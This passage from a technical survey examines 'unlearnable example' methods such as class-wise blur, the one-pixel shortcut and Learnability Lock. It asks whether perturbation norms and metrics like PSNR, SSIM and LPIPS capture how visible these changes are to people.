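For CIFAR-10 they use $k=3$ and $p_b=0.3$. The following example applies a filter $s$ of this kind to a tiny grey image $x$ with one bright pixel in the middle:

$$s=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2&0.1\\0.2&0.1&1\\0.1&0.2&0.1\end{pmatrix}\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2&0.2&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0.2&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0.8&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0.2&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0.2&0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

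When the filter is centred on the bright pixel, the bright pixel gets a weight of only 0.1. The other eight entries add up to 2.0 and all fall on pixels of 0.2, so the new value is 0.1 × 0.8 + 2.0 × 0.2 = 0.48. One step to the left, the entry of 1 falls on the bright pixel, and the new value is 1 × 0.8 + 1.1 × 0.2 = 1.02. This is the largest value in the image. After treating everything outside the image as black and dividing by 1.02, the result is

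$$\begin{pmatrix}0.27&0.33&0.33&0.33&0.12\\0.33&0.47&0.53&0.47&0.18\\0.33&1.00&0.47&0.53&0.18\\0.33&0.47&0.53&0.47&0.18\\0.27&0.33&0.33&0.33&0.12\end{pmatrix}$$

"Blur" is therefore only a partial description. The bright spot has leaked into its neighbours, but it has also moved one pixel to the left, because the 1 is to the right of the filter's centre. A 3 × 3 filter can shift the picture by up to one pixel in any direction, including diagonally. The pixel to the left of the centre went from 0.2 to 1, which is about 25 times the usual $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255. (In their conference slides, Sadasivan and colleagues draw the filter with the 1 in the centre, which would prevent the shift. The paper puts it in a random place.)

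The filter also changes the picture's brightness. Its entries add up to 2.1, so it multiplies the value of any flat area by 2.1 before the division by the maximum. In a picture with a large white area, the maximum would also rise to 2.1, and dividing by it would return flat areas to their original brightness. Here the bright spot is too small to raise the maximum that far, and the dark pixels around it end up more than twice as bright as before. The brightness change therefore depends on the picture, even though the filter is the same for the whole class.

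The border is darker than the interior because part of the filter falls outside the image there. It is darkest on the right, where the missing part includes the entry of 1. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, noticed the same dark edges in real blurred images and used them to detect the method.

For a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Sadasivan and colleagues use a 9 × 9 filter and lower $p_b$ to 0.06. This doesn't weaken the blur, because its strength depends on the filter size $k$ as well as $p_b$. The 80 random entries add up to 2.4 on average, which is 71% of the filter's total weight, compared with 55% for the eight random entries of a CIFAR-10 filter. The larger filter can also shift the image by up to four pixels.

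As with other class-wise patterns, the owner has to keep the filters secret and delete the originals. The procedure includes no test of how well a filter works. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) criticises blurring for this reason, arguing that an informed trainer can defeat patterns chosen by rule of thumb more easily than optimised ones.

### Why a blur multiplies where noise adds

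An image can be written as a sum of waves, which are regular patterns of light and dark. Slow waves make up the large areas of light and shade, and fast waves make up the edges and fine textures. The Fourier transform, written with a hat, gives the strength of the wave at each frequency $\omega$. With additive noise $\delta$ and with a filter $s$, the strengths in the altered image are

$$\hat{x}(\omega)+\hat{\delta}(\omega)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{s}(\omega)\,\hat{x}(\omega)$$

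The multiplication comes from the fact that filtering a wave gives another wave of the same frequency. Take a single row of pixels, a filter with the entries $(a,1,a)$, and a wave whose value at pixel $j$ is $\cos(\omega j)$. The filtered value is

$$a\cos(\omega(j-1))+\cos(\omega j)+a\cos(\omega(j+1))=(1+2a\cos\omega)\cos(\omega j)$$

With $a=0.3$, the slowest waves become 1.6 times as strong. The fastest wave, in which neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark, shrinks to 0.4 times its original strength. (A lopsided filter also moves the waves sideways, and the formula is only approximate near the border.)

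A blur can only strengthen or weaken what is already in the picture. Away from the image border, the CIFAR-10 filters change only the brightness of a blank wall, but they also change the texture in a photograph of grass. Additive noise can be identical in both pictures. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that because the blur is multiplicative, it can make large changes, especially along edges, without destroying the picture's meaning. They also expect this to help against adversarial training, which prepares a model for small additive changes.

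### A theorem about Gaussian data

Sadasivan and colleagues prove a result for a much simpler kind of data. There are two equally common classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each clean example is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu,I)$$

Each class forms a round cloud of points, one centred on $\mu$ and the other on $-\mu$. The best classifier divides them with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. Its accuracy is $\Phi(\|\mu\|_2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $\mu$ has length 2, accuracy is 97.7%.

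The data owner then filters each class with its own $(a_y,1,a_y)$, where $a_y$ is between 0 and 0.5. This is the same as multiplying each example by a matrix $A_y$, which has 1 along its diagonal, $a_y$ immediately on either side of it, and zeros elsewhere. The released data follow

$$A_yx\sim\mathcal{N}(yA_y\mu,\;A_y^2)$$

The second term is the covariance, which describes the shape of the cloud. The filter stretches the cloud in the directions of the slow waves and squeezes it in the directions of the fast ones. If the two classes get different values of $a_y$, their clouds have different shapes, and the best boundary between them is no longer flat. It is a quadratic surface:

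$$x^\top\big(A_{-1}^{-2}-A_{1}^{-2}\big)x+b^\top x+c=0$$

Here $b=2(A_{-1}^{-1}+A_1^{-1})\mu$, and $c$ depends only on the two filters. The classifier predicts class +1 when the left-hand side is positive. The quadratic term measures how much slow and fast variation an example contains, which helps identify the class of a filtered example.

This evidence does not help on clean data. Both clean clouds are round, so the quadratic term and the constant push examples of both classes towards the same answer, and only the linear term $b^\top x$ still separates them. Suppose $d=100$, $\mu$ has length 2, class −1 is unfiltered, and class +1 has $a_1=0.3$. The left-hand side should be positive for clean examples of class +1, but it averages about −57 or lower, whatever the direction of $\mu$. The classifier therefore puts nearly all of them in class −1, and its accuracy on clean data drops from 97.7%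 to just over 50%.

If both classes have the same filter, the quadratic term and the constant disappear and the boundary is flat again, though possibly slightly tilted. This agrees with a control experiment on real images, in which applying the same blur to all classes lowered accuracy by only about four points.

Sadasivan and colleagues prove that for any nonzero $\mu$ and any $a_{-1}$, the owner can find an $a_1$ that makes the classifier for the filtered data less accurate on clean data than the clean classifier. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the flat boundary is the best one for clean data, so any different boundary must do worse, if only by a tiny amount.

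The theorem also includes an upper limit on the accuracy, which would quantify the drop, but the printed formula seems to contain an error. As the two filters become nearly identical, the formula falls towards zero, even though the real accuracy stays above 50%. The simulations are better evidence for a large effect. Sadasivan and colleagues used 1,000 points in 100 dimensions and found that accuracy tended to be lower with stronger filters. In further simulations on the same kind of data, Li, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they made the matrices within a class more varied or the matrices of different classes more alike. Both results fit the idea that the damage comes from a consistent difference between classes.

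The theorem does not prove that blurring must work on real photographs. The Gaussian clouds overlap, so the best classifier for the filtered data has to use all the available information, including the filter. Real images of cats and trucks hardly overlap, so a network could in principle classify the blurred images perfectly by what they show, and it would then probably do well on clean images too. The theorem doesn't explain why training instead finds a network that relies on the filter. That depends on which features networks learn most easily, and the evidence for it comes from experiments. The model also leaves out the sideways shift and the division by the maximum, and it covers only two classes.

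### More pixels and stronger blur

Wu and colleagues' formula requires exactly one position to change. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) accordingly gives the one-pixel shortcut an $l_0$ budget of 1, counting pixels instead of colour values, and lists it alongside methods with a budget of 8/255 in $l_\infty$ or 1 in $l_2$. The method is therefore bounded in the number of pixels it changes, but not in how much the chosen pixel's colour can change.

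Wu and colleagues also raised the number of pixels per image:

| Pixels changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 94.01% | 15.56% | 15.24% | 9.74% | 9.71% |

Changing a second pixel makes almost no difference in ordinary training. Changing a third reduces accuracy to the level of random guessing, so more pixels can add little. Wu and colleagues note that extra pixels are easier to see but make the perturbation more effective when the trainer randomly covers or distorts parts of the images.

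For blurring, the corresponding limits are $k$ and $p_b$. Sadasivan and colleagues tested $p_b$ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. All three values prevented ordinary training from producing an accurate model, and clean test accuracy fell as the blur increased. Larger filters also had a stronger effect. (According to one sentence in the paper's appendix, 0.1 gives better protection, but this contradicts the plotted results and is presumably a slip.) They chose 0.3 because the images looked closer to the originals than at 0.5, and because at 0.1 a training method designed to undo the filters recovered much of the accuracy.

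With these standard settings, later researchers got weaker protection from both methods than the original papers had reported. The figures are clean test accuracies for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Original paper | Kim and Sandoval-Segura | Li, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 15.56% | 31.05% | 28.4% |
| Class-wise blur | 18.48% | 23.25% | 26.49% |

The one-pixel result roughly doubles, which reverses the order of the two methods. Some of the difference may come from training. For example, Wu and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data, and Li, Wang and colleagues trained for 80. Random variation also contributes, since Sadasivan and colleagues report an average of 21.34% over three runs elsewhere in their paper. The safest conclusion is that either method lowers accuracy from about 94% to between 15% and 31%.

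The kind of network matters less. Across six networks, including two vision transformers, accuracy after training on one-pixel data ranged from 11.45% to 22.19%. Wu and colleagues also trained versions of one design with between 0.37 million and 146 million weights, and found that larger networks did not tend to resist the shortcut. For blurred data, Sadasivan and colleagues report accuracies of 20.47% to 24.85% on three other networks.

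The design of the filter has a bigger effect. Li, Wang and colleagues made filters that blur only horizontally or only vertically, with nonzero entries only in the middle row or the middle column. Accuracy was 39.65% with the horizontal filters and 40.36% with the vertical ones, compared with the 26.49% they measured for the original method. *SoK* also lists methods derived from the blur for data other than images, including a version for audio and a method that applies class-wise transformations to three-dimensional point clouds.

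Both methods also work on larger images, though they don't reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing. On the first 100 classes of ImageNet, changing one of each image's 50,176 pixels lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.18% to 9.68%. Blurring lowered it from 80.66% to 8.96%. Random guessing would give 1%, and error-minimising noise, which is bounded, lowered accuracy to 1.26% in Sadasivan and colleagues' comparison. Error-minimising noise also did better on CIFAR-100, where it lowered accuracy to 1.60%, compared with 12.69% for blurring. So against ordinary training, a data owner gains no extra protection by giving up the norm limit. The main argument for giving it up concerns adversarial training.

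Both methods were also attractive at first because they were fast. Wu and colleagues needed about 30 seconds to find and apply the pixels for CIFAR-10, compared with about half an hour for error-minimising noise. Sadasivan and colleagues blurred CIFAR-10 in 10.8 seconds, CIFAR-100 in 15.5 seconds, and the ImageNet subset in about nine minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for error-minimising noise on that subset. This advantage has since mostly disappeared for small images. Perturbation-induced linearization stays within 8/255 and takes 41 seconds on CIFAR-10. Although the researchers used different computers, a difference of roughly 10 to 30 seconds is unlikely to matter to a data owner.

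## Cases that test the distinction

Strictly speaking, every change to an image is bounded. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so no value can change by more than 1, and no perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image can exceed $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4$ in the $l_2$ norm. "Unbounded" could mean that a perturbation is large or that the method sets no norm limit, and often only one of these is true.

### Measured sizes

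Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured the perturbations of seven methods. They computed the norm of the difference between each altered CIFAR-10 training image and its original, and averaged the results.

| Method | Their label | Average $l_2$ | Average $l_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise blur (CUDA) | Unbounded | 6.63 | 0.54 |
| Regions-4 | Bounded | 1.72 | 0.03 |
| Error-minimising noise | Bounded | 1.49 | 0.03 |
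| Fowl and colleagues' method | Bounded | 1.45 | 0.03 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | Bounded | 1.32 | 0.03 |
| One-pixel shortcut | Unbounded | 1.07 | 0.68 |
| Autoregressive noise | Bounded | 0.99 | 0.09 |

Kim and Sandoval-Segura write that both unbounded methods have substantially higher norms than the others. This is true of the blur, but it is true of the one-pixel shortcut only in $l_\infty$. In $l_2$, the one-pixel shortcut has a smaller norm than four of the five bounded methods. Changing a single pixel produces an $l_2$ norm of at most 1.73, while noise within 8/255 can reach 1.74. A data owner with an $l_2$ budget of 1.74 could therefore use the one-pixel shortcut on every CIFAR-10 image.

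Autoregressive noise, by contrast, keeps to its $l_2$ budget of 1, but its largest single change averages 0.09, or about 23/255, nearly three times the usual $l_\infty$ budget. The $l_0$ norm ranks the methods differently again, because the one-pixel shortcut changes one pixel and the other methods can change all 1,024. The blur is the only perturbation that is large in all three norms.

A method's average perturbation size can't show that the method is bounded, because a budget applies to every image and an average $l_\infty$ norm of 0.03 allows much larger changes to a few of them. The way to tell whether a method has a limit is to look at how it makes the perturbations.

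### Norm limits and shared perturbations

Whether a method limits the norm of its perturbations is separate from whether the images of a class share a perturbation. These properties are easy to confuse because the two best-known unbounded methods are both class-wise.

Most bounded methods since 2021 are sample-wise. A recent example comes from *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025). The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. The paper's algorithm estimates it by comparing each image with all the others. An image that resembles several classes about equally adds a lot to the estimate. The algorithm changes the images step by step to raise the estimate, and after each step it moves any image that exceeds the $l_p$ budget back within it.

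| | Norm limit | No norm limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Class-wise** | Class-wise error-minimising noise, Regions-4 | One-pixel shortcut, class-wise blur |
| **Sample-wise** | Sample-wise error-minimising noise, autoregressive noise, Bayes error optimisation | Error-minimising noise with a size penalty |

The only entry in the bottom right cell is Huang and colleagues' variant, which replaces the fixed budget with a penalty on larger noise. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) may also belong there. Its method uses a neural network to hide a generated picture inside each original image, with a training loss that penalises differences between the original and the result. A penalty alone sets no maximum on those differences, but Li and colleagues list the method as bounded in their survey.

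Sample-wise methods without a norm limit are possible in principle. An owner could make one by leaving out the final rescaling of autoregressive noise. In practice, without a norm limit, the owner needs another way to keep the image recognisable, usually a simple operation such as a blur. But if each image gets its own random blur, the blur no longer predicts the label.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable 3D Point Clouds*, tested this on point clouds, which describe three-dimensional shapes as lists of points in space. They trained a network on shapes that they had transformed differently for each shape, differently for each class, or identically for the whole dataset. Only the class-wise version greatly reduced accuracy. They point out that randomly transforming each training example is a standard way to make a model generalise better.

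### The dispute over Unlearnable Clusters

Li and colleagues mark *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) as bounded in their table, but in their discussion they present it as a representative unbounded method that works "without imposing norm constraints".

The method does not use the labels because it is designed for a trainer whose labels differ from the owner's. For example, the owner may have labelled a photograph "cat" while the trainer labels it "animal".

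1. Use a pretrained network to extract features from every image.
2. Sort the images into clusters with similar features, ten by default.
3. For each cluster, train a generator network to produce one pattern that moves the features of its images towards the centre of a different cluster.
4. Add the pattern to every image in the cluster.

The original paper settles the dispute. The algorithm takes an $l_\infty$ limit as one of its inputs and clips each pattern to it, both during the generator's training and at the end. In the experiments the limit is 16/255. Unlearnable Clusters is therefore bounded, at twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the survey's table is right. (The survey's discussion also cites class-wise blur as an example of a bounded method and, a few paragraphs later, of an unbounded one.)

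The method is harder to place on the other axis, because it is neither class-wise nor sample-wise. On a collection of pet photographs with 37 classes, it used only ten patterns. Photographs from the same class can get different patterns, and photographs from different classes can share one. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed photographs reached 12.21% accuracy, compared with 62.31% after training on clean images. Error-minimising noise made for a different set of labels lowered accuracy only to 52.96%.

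### A transformation with a budget

A transformation can also be kept within a norm limit, so the blur does not lack one simply because it is a transformation rather than added noise. *Learnability Lock* (Peng and Chen, 2022) applies one transformation to all images of a class and keeps every change within 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or 16/255 on ImageNet. The method is meant for owners such as photographers, who may want paying customers to be able to train on their work. For this reason the transformation is invertible, and its settings serve as a key that restores the original images almost exactly.

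In the simpler of their two versions, each value $x_j$ of an image becomes

$$x'_j=w_jx_j+b_j,\qquad 1-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\le w_j\le 1+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2},\qquad -\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\le b_j\le\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}$$

The weights $w_j$ and the shifts $b_j$ are the same for every image in a class. An algorithm much like the one for error-minimising noise chooses them. Since $x_j$ lies between 0 and 1, the change satisfies

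$$|x'_j-x_j|=|(w_j-1)x_j+b_j|\le\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}x_j+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\le\epsilon$$

With a budget of 8/255, a black value can change by at most 4/255, a value of 0.5 by 6/255, and a value at full brightness by 8/255. The limits on $w_j$ and $b_j$ guarantee the budget for any image, so the owner doesn't need to clip each perturbation separately. The other version uses a small convolutional network $h$ for each class and computes $x'=x+\epsilon\tanh(h(x))$. Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, no value changes by more than $\epsilon$.

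A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images altered with the simpler version reached 12.38% accuracy. After Peng and Chen undid the transformation with the key, a new network reached 90.66%, close to the 91.60% from training on the original images. The key for all ten classes consists of 61,440 numbers.

They also tried adversarial training with a radius of 8/255. It raised accuracy to 85.89% on error-minimising noise but only to 65.53% on their simpler transformation, even though both have the same budget. They suspect this is because scaling and shifting produce more complex patterns than added noise does. Whatever the reason, a method's resistance to adversarial training depends on more than the size of its changes, so it is harder to tell how much of the blur's resistance comes from having no norm limit.

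### Where a pixel norm fits badly

The norm of a perturbation is calculated from the differences at each pixel, so it can be very large even when the content has only moved. For example, an image might consist of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide and alternately black and white. A class-wise blur can shift this image one pixel sideways. If all the filter's entries except the one that produces the shift are close to zero, nearly every black pixel becomes white and nearly every white pixel becomes black. The norm of the perturbation is then close to its maximum, but the image still shows the same stripes.

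This problem is worse for three-dimensional shapes. Turning a chair by 120 degrees around a vertical axis moves each point by 1.73 times its distance from the axis, but the result is the same chair. Small random shifts of its points could have a far smaller norm and still make its surfaces rough. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason not to adapt image noise to point clouds, since the noise would move many points irregularly and could noticeably spoil the shape.

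They limit the settings of the transformations instead. Each class gets its own rotation, of up to 15 degrees around two of the axes and up to 120 degrees around the third, and its own scale, between 0.6 and 0.8 of the original size. For a dataset with 40 classes, they draw four random angles for each axis, which gives 64 combinations, and assign 40 of them to the classes. Optional twists go up to 20 degrees. They also exclude operations such as tapering, which can flatten a shape into a plane. On ModelNet40, a collection of 40 kinds of object, rotation and scaling together lowered the average accuracy of twelve networks from 85.89% to 14.09%.

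Gokul and Dubnov (2024), in *PosCUDA*, found that applying a class-wise blur to a whole audio recording made it incomprehensible. They therefore filter only a patch of 240 consecutive samples (the individual measurements that make up a digital recording), while a one-second clip contains thousands. Both the filter and the position of the patch depend on the class.

Besides patch length, their method has a blur factor, which they set to 0.01 or 0.3. This factor is a poor measure of the size of the change. As they describe the filter, its 80 entries are random numbers between 0 and the blur factor, with none set to 1, unlike in the image version. A blur factor of zero would therefore silence the patch instead of leaving it unchanged.

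Gokul and Dubnov check the sound quality with the Fréchet Audio Distance. A pretrained network extracts features from the original recordings and the altered ones, and the distance measures how much the two sets of features differ overall. It was below 0.001 on both datasets, where zero means no difference. This is encouraging, but a few badly damaged recordings can go unnoticed in a single number for a whole dataset. They also set no upper limit on the distance.

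The protection depends heavily on the type of network. With a blur factor of 0.01, a convolutional network's accuracy on short spoken commands fell from 90.52% to 7.14%, while a transformer's fell only from 66.80% to 60.77%.

### A definition that names the norm

These cases suggest defining boundedness as a guarantee in a particular norm. Let $T_k(x,y)$ be the version that the owner releases of an original $x$ with label $y$, where $k$ stands for any random choices or secret key. The method is bounded by $\epsilon$ in the $l_p$ norm if

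$$\|T_k(x,y)-x\|_p\le\epsilon\qquad\text{for every possible } x,\ y \text{ and } k$$

The owner must fix $\epsilon$ in advance, at a value smaller than the largest possible distance between two originals. Otherwise every method would count as bounded.

| Method | What the owner limits | Guaranteed norm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | Each value's change | 8/255 in $l_\infty$ |
| Error-minimising noise with a size penalty | Nothing, but larger noise costs more | None |
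| Autoregressive noise | Total length | 1 in $l_2$ |
| Unlearnable Clusters | Each value's change | 16/255 in $l_\infty$ |
| Learnability lock on CIFAR-10 | Weights and shifts, or the output of $\tanh$ | 8/255 in $l_\infty$ |
| One-pixel shortcut | Number of pixels | 1 pixel in $l_0$, and so 1.73 in $l_2$ |
| Class-wise blur | Filter size and blur parameter | None of practical use |
| Point-cloud transformations | Angles and scale | None |
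| Class-wise filter on an audio patch | Patch length and blur factor | 240 samples in $l_0$ |

The point-cloud method has no guaranteed limit on how far it moves points, because a rotation moves points farther when the shape is larger. Li and colleagues mark boundedness as not applicable to this method, but one can still measure how far the points move.

Zhang and colleagues use a more general condition, $d(x,\tilde{x})\le\epsilon$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the released version of $x$ and the measure of difference $d$ can vary with the kind of protection. $d$ can therefore suit rotations or audio better than a norm does. The condition still requires a limit for each item, which an average over a dataset does not provide.

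When researchers call a method bounded without naming a norm, they usually mean that it enforces an $l_2$ or $l_\infty$ budget on every image. In this sense, the one-pixel shortcut and the audio method are unbounded, despite their $l_0$ limits. Zhu and colleagues include a small norm restriction in their definition of unlearnable examples. Taken literally, their definition would exclude class-wise blur, which prevents learning in much the same way as the bounded methods. It is more useful to define unlearnable data by its effect on training and to state any norm limit separately.

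## Does a small norm mean that people see no change?

The usual argument for a norm limit is that a small norm means the released image looks the same as the original, and that an image that looks the same keeps its meaning. The second claim is hard to dispute, since people who see no difference between two pictures will presumably label them the same way. The first is about human eyesight, but research on unlearnable data supports it mainly with computed scores and sample pictures.

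Whether a picture "looks the same" also depends on whether the viewer has the original. A photographer who compares the released picture with the original may see a difference that a stranger, who has only the released one, would miss. The stranger could mistake a slight blur for soft focus, but a magenta dot on someone's forehead looks odd even without the original.

### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

The three most common scores all compare the altered image with the original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the simplest. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

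$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}},\qquad \mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\delta_j^2=\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of values in the image and MSE is the mean squared error. The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher is better. Halving every change adds about 6 dB. For images of a given size, PSNR is just the $l_2$ norm on a different scale, so it can't serve as independent evidence that a small $l_2$ norm is invisible.

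The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows at the same place in the two images. If a window has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in the original, $\mu'$ and $\sigma'^2$ in the altered image, and covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$ between the two, its score is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu\mu'+c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+c_2)}{(\mu^2+\mu'^2+c_1)(\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+c_2)}$$

The constants, usually $c_1=0.0001$ and $c_2=0.0009$, keep the fraction stable when a window is very dark or very plain. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

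Unlike PSNR, SSIM depends on what is in the picture. Suppose noise moves every pixel value up or down by 8/255, with equal probability and independently of the image. PSNR is 30.1 dB whatever the image, but SSIM falls to 0.48 in a window of plain colour and only to 0.99 in a textured window whose values have a standard deviation of 0.2. SSIM therefore reflects, at least roughly, that noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass.

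Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from the two images:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_q\big\|a_l\odot\big(\phi_{l,q}(x)-\phi_{l,q}(x')\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_{l,q}$ is the list of features at position $q$ in layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and $N_l$ is the number of positions in that layer. The weights $a_l$ come from fitting the score to people's judgements of which distorted image is closer to an original. Identical images score 0, and a lower score means a smaller predicted visual difference.

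### A test that every 8/255 perturbation passes

Liu and colleagues describe a PSNR above 30 dB and an SSIM above 0.95 as widely accepted signs of a high-quality image, and report that nearly all the methods they compared meet this standard. For PSNR, the budget alone guarantees it. If no value changes by more than $\epsilon$, the mean squared error is at most $\epsilon^2$, and

$$\mathrm{PSNR}\ge 20\log_{10}\frac{1}{\epsilon}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{8}\approx 30.07\ \text{dB}$$

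A budget of 8/255 guarantees a PSNR of at least 30 dB for any picture of any size. It is the largest budget in whole steps that does so, because 30 dB corresponds to a change of 8.06/255 in every value. The guarantee is 36.1 dB at 4/255 and 24.0 dB at 16/255. When a method with a budget of 8/255 passes the 30 dB test, the result confirms that the clipping worked but adds no evidence about what people see.

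Liu and colleagues' own method scores 30.2 dB, close to the lowest score possible under the limit. Changing every value by 7.9/255 would give the same score, so the method must change nearly every value by about as much as the limit allows.

The one-pixel shortcut passes automatically too. On a CIFAR-10 image, the worst case is a black pixel that turns white, which changes three of the 3,072 values by 1. The mean squared error is then 1/1,024, and PSNR is 30.1 dB. The test is even more lenient for larger images. In a black picture of 224 × 224 pixels, one white pixel gives 47 dB, and 50 white pixels, enough for a line across more than a fifth of the picture, still give just over 30 dB.

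*Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with one that puts a visible watermark, a university's badge, on every photograph. The badged photographs scored 28.44 dB, less than 2 dB below the lowest possible score for a perturbation within 8/255.

We can estimate PSNR for both families from the average $l_2$ norms that Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured on CIFAR-10, because PSNR on images of this size is $34.87-20\log_{10}\|\delta\|_2$.

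| Method | Norm limit | Estimated PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive noise | 1 in $l_2$ | 35.0 dB |
| One-pixel shortcut | 1 pixel in $l_0$ | 34.3 dB |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 8/255 in $l_\infty$ | 32.5 dB |
| Fowl and colleagues' method | 8/255 in $l_\infty$ | 31.6 dB |
| Error-minimising noise | 8/255 in $l_\infty$ | 31.4 dB |
| Regions-4 | 8/255 in $l_\infty$ | 30.2 dB |
| Class-wise blur | None of practical use | 18.4 dB |

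(Averaging the PSNR of each image separately would give slightly higher numbers. For the blur, Liu and colleagues report 18.8 dB.)

The order is the same as for the $l_2$ norm, so the one-pixel shortcut again does better than most of the bounded methods. Yet a single bright dot can be easy to spot, because all of the change is in one place. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives a one-pixel change as an example of a perturbation with a small norm and a large effect on what people see. The dot's visibility must also depend on the size at which the image is displayed. A CIFAR-10 image at its original size is smaller than most icons, and enlarging it enough to see what it shows also enlarges the dot into a coloured square.

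### Equal budgets, unequal scores

If the budget determined how visible a change is, methods with the same budget should get similar scores. *Unlearnable Faces* (Oh, Park and Lee, 2026) compared six ways of protecting photographs from face recognition by pasting faces 50 to 200 pixels wide onto background scenes and scoring the protected faces.

| Method | Largest change | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
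| Robust error-minimising noise | 8/255 | 39.3 dB | 0.953 | 0.073 |
| Error-minimising noise | 8/255 | 32.9 dB | 0.912 | 0.104 |
| Oh and colleagues' method | 8/255 | 32.7 dB | 0.917 | 0.161 |
| Transferable noise | 8/255 | 36.5 dB | 0.907 | 0.165 |
| Segue | 8/255 | 31.3 dB | 0.900 | 0.240 |
| Linearly separable patterns | 43.7/255 | 31.3 dB | 0.867 | 0.252 |

Transferable noise is a variant meant to keep working on other datasets. Segue uses a generator network trained on faces. The linearly separable patterns are those of Yu and colleagues, with their original $l_2$ budget.

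Among the five methods with a budget of 8/255, LPIPS varies by more than a factor of three. The scores can also rank methods differently. For example, transferable noise has a better PSNR than ordinary error-minimising noise but a worse LPIPS. All six methods pass the 30 dB PSNR test, but only robust error-minimising noise also reaches an SSIM of 0.95. Oh and colleagues still call all six imperceptible at the images' normal size, including the patterns that change some values by more than five times the usual budget.

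Part of the explanation is that some methods don't use their whole budget. A PSNR of 39.3 dB corresponds to a typical change of 2.8/255, about a third of what the budget allows. The texture of the change also matters. Oh and colleagues' method has almost the same PSNR as error-minimising noise, but it produces broad, smooth patterns rather than fine grain, and its LPIPS is about 50% higher.

*FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, with 100 images and a budget of 8/255 for every method. Error-minimising noise scored 38.71 dB, about 7 dB more than the estimate from Kim and Sandoval-Segura's measurements, although the method, image collection and budget are nominally the same. *FUSE* used the class-wise version, which may explain the gap. Linearly separable patterns, which came last in LPIPS in the face study, came second of six once they had to fit the same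 budget as the other methods.

Cai and colleagues' method had the best (lowest) LPIPS, at 0.016. GUE, a competing method, had a slightly higher SSIM (0.996 compared with 0.992) and almost the same PSNR, but its LPIPS was more than twice as high. Researchers who want to call their noise the least visible can therefore often find a metric that supports the claim.

### Disagreements about the same images

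Researchers also disagree about whether people can see a change of 8/255. Liu and colleagues call it "commonly considered imperceptible". Wang, Tian and colleagues write that this limit "does not guarantee imperceptibility to humans" and say the noise is visible in their own sample images. They use 4/255 instead.

They report PSNR for complete protected images, which contain a hidden watermark as well as the noise. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the averages were 41.25 dB with a noise budget of 4/255, 35.54 dB with 8/255 and 30.74 dB with 16/255. They consider 8/255 too visible, yet the average passes the 30 dB test even at 16/255.

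The disagreement over the one-pixel shortcut is partly about which images are meant. Wu and colleagues say that people cannot distinguish CIFAR-10-S, which combines the one-pixel change with error-minimising noise, from the original CIFAR-10. They say that images with only the one-pixel change look "virtually the same" as the originals. If people can't tell CIFAR-10-S from the originals, the one-pixel change alone should be even harder to notice. However, Kim and Sandoval-Segura show a one-pixel image next to bounded ones and call its perturbation noticeable.

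CIFAR-10-S also shows how arbitrary the 30 dB threshold is. With Kim and Sandoval-Segura's average norms, the noise and the dot each pass it, but together they score about 29.6 dB and fail.

Few dispute that class-wise blur is visible. Liu and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.80, a PSNR of 18.8 dB, and an average change of about 21.87/255 per pixel. But PSNR and SSIM probably exaggerate how different the pictures look, because both compare the images position by position, so the filter's sideways shift lowers the scores.

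### Tests with viewers

Several studies have tested this with people, but using adversarial examples, not unlearnable data. The broadest, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), tested $l_p$ norms for every $p$ from zero to infinity and concluded that none of them fits human perception. Nor did SSIM, distances between the features of a deep network, or the earth mover's distance (the cost of rearranging one image's brightness into the other's). An earlier study by Sharif and colleagues tested only the $l_0$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ norms.

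The 2019 study also surveyed 32 papers to see why researchers use these norms. Of the 27 that used pixel norms, about half did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification. The claim that 8/255 is imperceptible spread through the literature on unlearnable data in much the same way.

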